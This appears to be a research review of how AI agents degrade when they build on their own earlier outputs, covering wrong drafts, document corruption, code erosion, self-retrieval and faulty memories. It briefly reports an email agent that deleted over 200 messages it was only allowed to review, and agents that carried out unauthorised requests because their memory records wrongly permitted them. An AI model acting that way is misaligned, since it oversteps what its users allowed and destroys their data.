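Cheng and colleagues added repeated warnings that the draft's final answer was incorrect, which should help if the models were simply failing to notice the errors. Nemotron-32B recovered part of its loss on AIME 2024, scoring 77% with the warnings, 68% without them and 84% with no draft. But GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warnings (25%) than without them (44%), and it scored 66% with no draft.

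On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, five of six models did better with a wrong draft labeled as wrong than with no draft. This may be partly because the test is multiple choice, so learning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from.

The researchers also analyzed separately the runs in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. In those runs, Nemotron-7B scored 83% on the AIME 2025 problems, above its 68% without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 40% to 16% on another competition. This comparison favors the models because it includes only runs in which they checked the draft correctly. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) also found that models they had trained on planted errors often repeated a mistake after catching it.

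Another option is to clean up the draft before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

- **Revising.** The model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes, then solves the problem with the new version in view.
- **Filtering.** The model first writes a plan from the problem alone, then keeps only the steps of the draft that seem correct and fit the plan.

Filtering was more reliable than revising. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 58% without a draft, 34% with a wrong one, 27% after revising and 58% after filtering. A model that revises a draft has to work from the text that misleads it, whereas the plan used in filtering comes from a model that hasn't seen the draft. On a code-reasoning test, however, filtering recovered only 8 of the 21 points the same model had lost. Both methods also at least double the computation, and the extra passes may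 account for some of the improvement.

Finally, they trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples taught it to reuse a correct draft and to reject a wrong one and start over. With a wrong draft, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 18% to 41%, but its scores on the three other competitions rose by only 2 to 7 points. With a correct draft, its AIME 2024 score fell from 73% to 51%. An agent trained this way might ignore an earlier mistake, but it would also benefit less from its earlier correct work.

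### Does reasoning cure the effect?

Reasoning made the effect disappear in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but most of Cheng and colleagues' models still did worse, although all of them reasoned before answering. Both groups tested Qwen3 in thinking mode, so a difference between model families can't fully explain the different results.

| | Running sum | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
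| New task | The next step of an easy sum | The same hard problem again |
| What the model sees of earlier work | Bare totals | A full written solution |
| Earlier hidden reasoning | Absent | Absent |
| Apparent author of the errors | The model itself | Unnamed, in the user's prompt |
| Instructions about earlier work | Keep a running total | Check the draft, then solve |
| Qwen3 in thinking mode | Stable accuracy | Usually a large drop |

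Both groups deleted hidden reasoning, so that does not explain the difference. The instruction to check the draft explains little of it. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the science questions rose only from 36% to 38%. The model scored 58% without a draft.

The most likely explanations are that the wrong drafts contained worked solutions and that they addressed the same problem the model had to solve. A model can follow the method in a worked solution, and the Gemma 3 result suggests that visible faulty reasoning can do harm. But Nam and colleagues' results on spatial problems suggest that a wrong answer without any working is enough to do harm when the question is the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on those problems even though it reasoned before answering, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

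Perhaps reasoning protects a model when redoing the work is easy. Adding one number takes little effort, so the model doesn't need to rely on its old answers. On a competition problem, it may be unsure of its approach, so an earlier attempt has more influence. Researchers could test this by running the same reasoning models on the running sum with full faulty working left in the transcript, and on competition problems with only a wrong final number left. If visible working matters most, adding it to the running sum should bring the effect back, and removing it from the competition problems should weaken the effect. If facing the same hard problem again matters most, removing the working should make little difference.

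Such a test would also need drafts of neutral text. Cheng and colleagues compared a wrong draft with no draft, so some of the drop could come from the extra text rather than the error. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context makes models reason for less time, and that asking them to think harder doesn't undo this. But the loss from extra text may be small in newer models. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by about two points at most.

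Deleting old reasoning can't help with a mistake in the reasoning a model is still writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The error carried through to the final answer in 28% of cases when a model judged the results, or 43% when fixed rules were used. In the other cases, the model corrected the error or reached the right answer anyway.

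### Leaving out the model's own replies

In ordinary conversations, the model makes the errors itself. In the best-known study of this, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete tasks into pieces and revealed them to the model over several turns. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, in conversations of only about eight turns. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early, and stick to their guesses when the real details arrived.

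Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because a task given in pieces may be harder even for a model that has made no mistakes. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, kept the pieces the same and varied only whether the model could see its own earlier replies. On 48 math problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% without its earlier replies and 69% with them. Mistral-7B solved 35% without them and 6% with them. The smaller difference for Llama 4 Scout (96% without and 85% with) was not statistically significant. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to their content.

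In a second experiment, three models tracked quantities such as budgets and stock over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not become harder. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. This gain shows what good record-keeping could achieve, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by the errors, because the summary supplied the right numbers as well as removing the wrong ones. The replies' consistency and logical coherence fell much less than their accuracy, so a user might not notice the errors.

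In everyday chats, a model often doesn't need the full text of its earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on real conversations, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. A model acting as judge often rated the resulting answers at least as highly as those based on the full history. More than a third of the users' later messages could be answered without any history.

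*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tests a more selective method. A second model writes a description of the task from the user's messages alone, checks the first model's work against it, and rebuilds the context if it finds a problem. On coding tasks selected for difficulty and revealed in pieces, this raised the success rate from 16% to 64%. When the second model also had access to the first model's replies while writing the description, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention, and telling it to ignore the replies did not solve the problem. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that filtering with an independent plan was more reliable than revising a bad draft.

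That study includes GPT-5.4, which also performed better without its earlier replies when the user's messages contained the whole task. None of the experiments described here tests GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in the newest models.

In a simulated telecom support task, removing a model's earlier turns reduced the success rate to 0% for every model tested, because those turns held the only record of its tool calls and their results. The selective method avoided this but still scored 7 to 12 points below the full transcript, a difference that was not statistically significant in three runs.

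## Experiments on damage left in files and code

Clearing an agent's transcript does not remove its mistakes from the files. To study the effect of the files alone, researchers can start every step with a fresh transcript, so that earlier actions influence the model only through the files. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this, DELEGATE-52 with documents from 52 professional fields and SlopCodeBench with programs that agents write and then keep extending.

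### Edits that should cancel out

Grading a long series of edits normally requires a correct version of the document after each one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by pairing every edit with a second edit that undoes it. For example, with a nonprofit's accounting ledger, the first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge the files back into one, in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger, so any difference from the original is damage.

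```
s_0  =  the original document
s_k  =  undo_k( edit_k( s_{k−1} ) )        one round trip, two interactions
score after k round trips  =  similarity( s_0, s_k )
```

Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives the current documents and one instruction. It doesn't receive the original documents or any record of earlier edits, so each round trip starts with any damage left by the previous one.

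Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity measure for each field. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The other fields include Python code, crystallography, music notation and family trees. In all, there are 310 sets of documents, each with five to ten pairs of edits. The document to be edited is usually a few pages long, and the model also receives some related documents that it doesn't need.

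The score measures how well a document survives, not how well the model did each edit. A model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to undo. GPT 5.4, used as a judge, rated about one step in six as only partly done, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### How much the documents lose

All 19 models damaged the documents. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score at 80.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1% and GPT 5.4 at 71.5%. On average, the models lost about half of the content. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but 48% and 64% after ten.

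The losses varied a lot between fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work, in only 11 of the 52 fields. In Python, however, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly, so the large average losses are a poor guide to how a coding agent treats Python files.

In a longer test, GPT 5.4 fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% after 100, and GPT 4.1 fell from 49% to 33%. Both declines slowed but continued through the end of the test.

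Larger documents did worse. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens ended at 91% and documents of about 10,000 tokens at 60%. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Laban and colleagues describe this as snowballing, but these results don't show that the effect accelerated. If every round trip had added another 0.7 points to the difference, it would have been about 7 points after ten, almost twice the measured 3.6.

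Removing the unneeded documents raised the final scores of four GPT models by 3 to 8 points. Giving the same models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 lost only 3 points and ran code more often than the older models, which mostly rewrote files without using code.

Laban and colleagues call their tool setup basic. In a later statement, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft adds that the setup doesn't represent production systems built for particular kinds of work, which can check results between steps or use specialized tools. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking and says it doesn't measure overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. It reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models over 20 interactions,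 and under 1% for Python.

### A few large failures

The average scores decline smoothly, but in a typical run the document stays almost intact through several round trips and then loses a large part of its content at once. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures account for 81% to 97% of the total damage, depending on the model.

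One way to look for contamination as well as persistence is to ask whether critical failures become more frequent as a run goes on. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one in 6.5% of runs in the first round trip. If that rate had stayed the same, the share of runs with at least one critical failure after ten round trips would have been

```
1 − (1 − 0.065)^10  =  49%
```

The actual share was 38.1%. The same calculation gives too high a figure for every one of the 19 models, including these four:

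| Model | Critical failure in the first round trip | By the tenth, at a constant rate | By the tenth, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5 | 14.9% | 80% | 71.5% |

Among Gemini runs with no critical failure so far, about 6% had one per round trip, on average, over the first six round trips, and about 2% over the last four. GPT 5 comes closest to showing a rise, from 14.9% in the first round trip to 18.0% in the third, but its rate fell afterwards. With a few hundred runs, the rise could easily be chance.

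The damage persists, but these figures do not show a rising failure rate. Because they cover only the first critical failure in each run, they could show whether small errors lead to a critical failure, but not whether one critical failure leads to another. Contamination would probably be strongest in the latter case.

### What could hide a rising rate

As with METR's tasks, a mix of easy and difficult documents could hide a rising rate. Laban and colleagues found that models did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, so difficulty does vary.

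To see how much this could matter, suppose that Gemini 3.1 Pro never had a critical failure on 60% of the documents. All of its critical failures would then come from the other 40%, and its first-round rate on those would be 6.5/40 = 16%. If that rate stayed constant, 33% of all runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth round trip. The measured share is 38.1%, so the rate on the difficult documents would have to rise, averaging about 26% per round trip. The 60% is hypothetical, but the data don't rule it out, since 61.9% of the runs had no critical failure. The data are therefore compatible both with a rate that falls to 2% and with one that rises well above its starting level.

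Repeated edits also complicate the results, because most sets have fewer than ten pairs of edits and the later round trips reuse some. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 ended at 87% when it repeated a single pair ten times and at 67% when it cycled through different pairs. Gemini's failure rate dropped after the sixth round trip, around when many sets would have run out of new edits.

The repetition test is also mild evidence against contamination. The first round trip had already damaged the documents, yet repeating the same edit caused little further loss. If damaged text were a strong cause of new errors, the losses should have continued. The test isn't conclusive, though, because details destroyed in the first round trip couldn't be lost again.

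Earlier damage sometimes ruined later work. Among round trips that ended with a score below 20%, the GPT 5.4 judge classified 8% of the steps as impossible because earlier errors had removed what the instruction referred to. This is a simple form of contamination, though it occurs mainly in documents that are already badly damaged.

A direct test would have a model make the same new edit to a damaged copy and an intact copy of one document, and count only the new errors. Laban and colleagues did not make this comparison. The newest models in their study date from early 2026. Scores had been rising quickly until then, from 15% for GPT 4o to 72% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

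### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar process in code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one it receives new requirements and extends its existing program. The researchers keep the agent's working directory but delete everything else, including the conversation.

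In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers plain text searches in Python files. The second adds two more programming languages, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design, and it never sees the tests.

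Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of code quality. One is erosion, the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions. They calculate it from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which increases with every added branch or loop.

```
mass of a function  =  CC × √(lines of code)
erosion             =  mass of functions with CC above 10  /  mass of all functions
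verbosity           =  lines that are wasteful or duplicated  /  all lines
```

For example, a function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Ten functions that each have 25 lines and a complexity of 4 have a mass of 20 each, for a total of 200. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%. For verbosity, 137 rules identify wasteful code, such as an unnecessary copy of a list.

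Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 by the eighth checkpoint, with the same pair of branches written out separately for each of seven command-line options. The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2-fold between the start and the end of a problem.

No agent got through every checkpoint of any problem. The strict solve rate counts checkpoints where an agent passes all the tests for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate covers only the main functions that the requirements describe. GPT 5.5 had the best strict rate in the paper, 14.8%, and an isolated rate of 28.1%. Its core rate was 66.8%, so most failures involved error handling and less obvious cases.

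### Newer models, cleaner code

In late November 2026, the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* included several newer models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict rate, at 16.3%, or 32 of the 196 checkpoints, only three more than GPT 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest core rate, at 74%, and a strict rate of 14.3%.

GPT-6 Astra passed all of the current tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of these, nearly half, it failed an earlier test because of a problem with older features. Some of these problems must have persisted from an earlier checkpoint, but in other cases the agent may have broken something that used to work.

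More computing effort can produce cleaner code without solving more problems. Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.50 at its highest effort setting, down from 0.70 at medium effort, but it cost four times as much and its strict rate was slightly lower. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at the highest setting was only 0.16. However, Snorkel AI lists 83% of that code as flagged by the rules for wasteful code. Both figures can't be right if verbosity counts the flagged lines, so the verbosity figures need some caution.

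Orlanski and colleagues compared code from the agents they tested with the histories of 473 Python projects written by human programmers. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded. Its erosion also grew faster, by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with 0.005 between sampled versions of the human projects.

The comparison of growth rates is less convincing than the comparison of levels. A checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while two sampled versions of a mature project might differ by a minor fix or by years of work. The rules for wasteful code also target habits common in agents' code, which could make human code look better than it is.

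Asking agents for better code improved it mainly at the start. One prompt told them to avoid specific bad habits, such as deep nesting and needless checks. With three GPT models, this prompt reduced verbosity by about a third and erosion by 34% to 58%. The code still got worse at about the same rate from checkpoint to checkpoint, except with GPT 5.4, whose code improved. The prompt also lowered the strict solve rate by 2.4 points on average.

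Eroded code seems to make an agent's later work somewhat more expensive, but not noticeably less correct. If bad code caused later failures, eroded programs should do worse at the next checkpoint, but the correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was practically zero (−0.018). Erosion did correlate with a higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.167), though program length predicted cost much better (0.502).

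### Are later checkpoints simply harder?

In SlopCodeBench, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The agents' own earlier code may have caused the drop, but the later requirements may also be harder. For instance, searching code by its structure is harder than searching for a word. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because every agent reaches a later checkpoint with only its own code.

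In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents also add features to a program in stages. They succeeded at 70.2% of stages after passing the previous one and at 22.6% after failing it. This comparison has the same limitation, because a difficult project would produce this pattern even if the stages had no effect on one another. However, an analysis of the failed later stages found defects from earlier stages in 72.9% of them, and in 47.1% those defects explained the whole failure. This suggests that damage often persists from one stage to the next.

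Researchers can test whether an agent's earlier code harms its later work by giving it the same next task twice, once starting from its own code and once from a correct version written by someone else. The task is equally difficult both times, so a difference in results must come from the starting code. Orlanski and colleagues avoid this swap because, they note, it would stop early decisions from causing later damage, which is the effect they want to observe. But the swap would also show how much of the decline that effect explains.

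In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a large version of this test. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. In one condition, the agent worked through the milestones in sequence, building on its own code. In the other, it started each milestone from the project's real code at that point. Scores were above 80% on the real code, but no agent scored more than 38% on its own code. On the machine learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% with the real code and 21.1% with its own.

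The milestones themselves are therefore manageable, and difficulty can't explain the drop. But much of it may be persistence. The score combines recall, the share of new tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, which falls when old tests fail:

```
precision  =  (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)
score      =  2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. Suppose an agent makes all 17 new tests pass and breaks nothing, but 50 old tests still fail because of its earlier work. If those 50 count as broken, as they appear to, precision is 18/68 = 26% and the score is 42%, although the agent did everything right at this milestone. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady pace while old failures piled up, which fits this explanation.

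The swap changed the agent's transcript as well as the code, because in the continuous condition the agent kept a shortened record of its earlier work. This sometimes helped. In the middle of a project, agents needed about 17% fewer steps per milestone than when they started fresh, apparently because they were already familiar with the project.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating contamination. For each task in existing sets of real software tasks, they deleted the functions the task would involve and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed all of the project's existing tests but did not already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code. Because both versions passed the same tests, the design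 filters out most errors that would simply have persisted.

The agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one. Some task sets are so small that a 12.5-point drop for GPT-5 amounts to two tasks out of 16. The combined results are more reliable. In 454 cases, an agent solved a task on only one version of the code, and in 64% of these it succeeded on the human-written version, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

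The effect is real but much smaller than the drop Deng and colleagues measured. We would expect this if most of their drop comes from old errors that remain in the code. However, a chain of many milestones also gives contamination more time to build up than a single follow-on task does. The human code may also have had an unfair advantage, since the models could have seen these well-known projects during training. The models Patel and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best.

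Standard measures of code quality, including complexity, mostly did not explain which tasks went wrong, much as erosion did not predict failures in SlopCodeBench. The best predictors were small differences in how the rewritten functions checked their inputs and handled errors. The billing agent's `round_cents` has a similar flaw, which its first test did not catch.

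## Searching and remembering what the agent itself wrote

Most codebases are too large for an agent to read in full, so it searches for the parts it needs. Once it has edited files and saved notes, some search results will be its own work, often with nothing to show who wrote them.

### How a search works

The agent writes a short query. A search program scores each passage in the retrieval store by how well it matches the query. The harness copies the highest-scoring passages into the transcript, and the model doesn't see the rest.

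Word matching scores a passage by the query words it contains, and rare words count for more. The most common version, BM25, also adjusts for repeated words and for the length of the passage. Vector search uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the query's list q and the passage's list p:

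```
score  =  (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)
```

*Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that combines both methods with a map of which functions call which. On a set of real software tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50.4% with this index and 41.9% without it. Other agents search the current files for exact strings, so their results are always up to date but can still include text the agent itself wrote.

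Besides its edits and notes, an agent may reread its own summaries, because many harnesses have the model summarize older turns when the transcript grows too long. The summary replaces those turns in the transcript, so the agent reads it without having to search for it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a news report about an email agent whose owner had told it to ask before acting. The instruction was lost when the harness shortened the transcript, and the agent deleted over 200 messages it was only supposed to review. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a summary can also leave out doubts about a finding.

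### Why the agent's own text ranks high

Suppose an agent is working on a shipping program that sometimes has to repeat a request to a delivery company. At step 12 it guesses that the program should wait 5 seconds before trying again and writes this in a code comment. At step 20 it saves a note with the same number. The delivery company asks for 30 seconds in its guide, which is also in the store. At step 60 the agent searches for "retry delay failed request".

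The store has 1,000 passages, and a word that appears in n of them has a weight of ln(1,000/n). If "retry" appears in 10 passages, "delay" in 20, "failed" in 50 and "request" in 200, their weights are 4.6, 3.9, 3.0 and 1.6.

| Passage | Author | Word score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry delay for a failed request: 5 seconds | Agent, step 20 | 13.1 | 0.96 |
| Retry failed request after 5 s | Agent, step 12 | 9.2 | 0.80 |
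| Write every failed request to the log | Human | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| If a request times out, wait 30 seconds before calling again | Human | 1.6 | 0.48 |

The cosines come from made-up lists of three numbers, whereas real lists have hundreds or thousands. The query is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the guide is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

If the harness returns the top two passages, the agent gets its own guess twice under either method and doesn't see the guide. The same model wrote the query, the comment and the note, so they share words that the guide's human author didn't use. Vector search ranks the guide third instead of fourth.

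Some search programs also favor text by language models in general. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to the text's low perplexity, meaning a language model can easily predict its wording. Training seems to matter too. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that before supervised training, one search model, E5, strongly favored model-written text on one dataset and human-written text on another. After the training, it favored model-written text on both. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) likewise points to training on relevance labels. These experiments used documents rather than an agent's code and notes, where the preference may be stronger or weaker.

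The two results in the example also look like independent confirmation, because they come from different places and agree. Suppose the agent starts out 50% confident that the delay is 5 seconds, and that a reliable source would report 5 seconds 80% of the time if that were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. Two independent sources reporting 5 seconds would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16 and justify 94% confidence. Since both passages record the same guess, the agent's confidence should stay at 50%.

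This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, except that a search result arrives as a tool output, outside the model's own turn. The models Tsui tested corrected errors in a user's message more often than their own, so this difference could help, but a bare "5 seconds" contains no visible error to correct.

### Indexes that lag behind edits

A search index is a processed copy of the codebase, so it can be out of date for a while after an edit. Some tools read a function's text from the current file but take its connections to other functions from the index. Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, points out that such a tool can return a combination that never existed, such as a function's new code with a link to a function that no longer has that name. This mixed result can be more confusing than a fully outdated one because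 part of it matches the edit the agent just made.

Shi renamed a function in an open-source project and immediately queried three tools. CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp each mixed new code with old links in all 30 trials, while Shi's own tool, Codetrip, never did. In another test, a version of Codetrip without its protection against such mixing gave a mixed or invalid answer in 2 of 150 trials. Both bad answers came within a millisecond of the edit, and the tool returned correct answers less than a second later. An agent that takes a few seconds to write its next request would not encounter these errors. The risk is greater with codebase-memory-mcp, which in this setup stayed out of date until someone told it to rebuild the index.

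Outdated code can lead a model into errors it would not make with no code at all. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 cases in which programmers had changed a function's arguments, and asked two models to write code that called the function. When shown only the old version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made an obsolete call in 15 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Neither made any when shown the current version or no code from the project. But without project code the models got only one case right, compared with 17 and 15 with the current version. When they saw both versions, obsolete calls fell to 4 and 5 of the 17, whichever version came first.

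The prompts didn't identify the current version, and the old code came from human programmers' past work. An agent that has just changed a function may still have the edit in its transcript, which should help it notice the conflict. A lagging index can also protect an agent by returning code from before its latest mistake, as searching a deliberately frozen copy would.

No published experiment seems to have measured how an agent's success within one episode is affected by searching a codebase or document store that it has already edited. Shi tested the search tools' answers without an agent and lists such experiments as a next step. Bhola and colleagues measured agents' success, but each run began with a newly built index, so they did not test updating the index after edits. Most of the evidence on self-written text comes from agents that carry a memory from one task to the next.

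### Copying old solutions

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store each finished task and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next. One agent answered questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes in it.

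The researchers compared four rules for what to store:

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues measured the harm from errors by giving the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct path in place of its own output. The agent did better with the corrected examples. When it stored every result, this advantage grew during the run, which is what contamination would produce. When it stored only results that matched the known answer, the advantage shrank and eventually disappeared, though in practice an agent rarely has a known answer to check against.

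### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Some systems store short lessons instead of whole solutions and have the model revise them after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested this on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from colored grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without a memory. It was then given the correct solution to each puzzle and updated its lessons one puzzle at a time. After ten rounds with these lessons, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

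The paper's abstract states that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the problems it had solved before, but the body gives 54% as the share it still solved, which makes the failure rate about 46%. The body's figure fits the reported scores.

Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved can exaggerate a later drop, because some of those successes may have been luck. In ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged only 58.5% without a memory. Comparing scores within the memory condition avoids this problem and still shows a decline, from 55.1% after the first pass through the puzzles to 38.5% after the tenth.

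Zhang's web article about the same work, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows how a lesson can lose its content. A model was learning to recolor the largest object in a grid. Its first lesson mentioned the maximum size, but after 50 rewrites the lesson referred only to the maximum of some unnamed numerical property. Another lesson recommended a heat source for changing the state of a substance, although some of the tasks required freezing.

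Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of the update does the damage:

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds new lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds new lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging single step. But in this sequence, preventing rewrites gained 7 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. The model apparently wrote worse lessons when it could read its earlier ones.

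Newer models show a milder pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory. When it managed its own memory, its score peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% without a memory to a peak of 58%, and ended at 48%. Some of the decline from each peak may be chance, because a peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

Cerruti and colleagues found a similar problem in memories of who had permission to do what. When a model wrote structured records from the full history at once, a second model relying on them carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests. When the first model saw only its previous records and the newest messages at each update, the second model carried out 27.7%.

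In another experiment, the model that kept the records also received the second model's action log. It created 171 permission records that cited only this log, compared with 4 when the log lines contained no information. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three points, but the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out fell by 14 points.

### Skills that outlast their deletion

An agent's memory can also contain skills, which are short written instructions for a type of task. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write new skills after each of five rounds on 50 terminal tasks, with all of its existing skills in view. Its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth, by which time it had 179 skills.

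Deleting the eight skills that the researchers identified as harmful recovered only about 2 of the 12 points lost. Also deleting the skills that the agent had written under the influence of those eight brought the total to about 7. One faulty skill, for resolving conflicts between versions of a file, had led the agent to write two more, which kept causing failures after the original was deleted.

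With 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, and the error bands are about 30 points wide, so the rise and fall could be partly chance. The remaining skills all went into the prompt, so their number alone may also have done harm. The model's weights never changed, so restoring the skills from the third round should restore the agent's performance, though the agent would lose anything useful it learned later. Shang and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call the damage irreversible.

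A defective skill can even raise an agent's average score. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) describes a math test in which one answer option recurred and was correct whenever it appeared. An agent's skill included a rule for picking that option. Accuracy rose from 11% to 72% on the 53 questions with that option and fell from 53% to 44% on the other 71. Accuracy over the whole test rose by about 21 points, so the overall score alone would not show the decline on those 71 questions.

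### Do agents follow what they wrote?

Bad lessons can do little damage if agents ignore them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four kinds of agent used their memories by tampering with them. Replacing full records of past tasks with irrelevant ones usually hurt performance, but replacing condensed lessons with irrelevant text, or even strings of symbols, usually made little difference. This was true even for an agent that had only lessons to draw on.

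However, average success rates can hide effects that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In some, the agent pursued a goal suggested by a lesson instead of the user's, and in others it relied on a lesson about a page's layout without checking the page. The decline that Zhang and colleagues measured also implies that the model was using its lessons in some way.

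Agents seem more likely to follow a memory that is specific and relevant to the decision. When a structured record in Cerruti and colleagues' study wrongly allowed an action, the second model took that action in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the record, the model took it in 1 of 390 trials.

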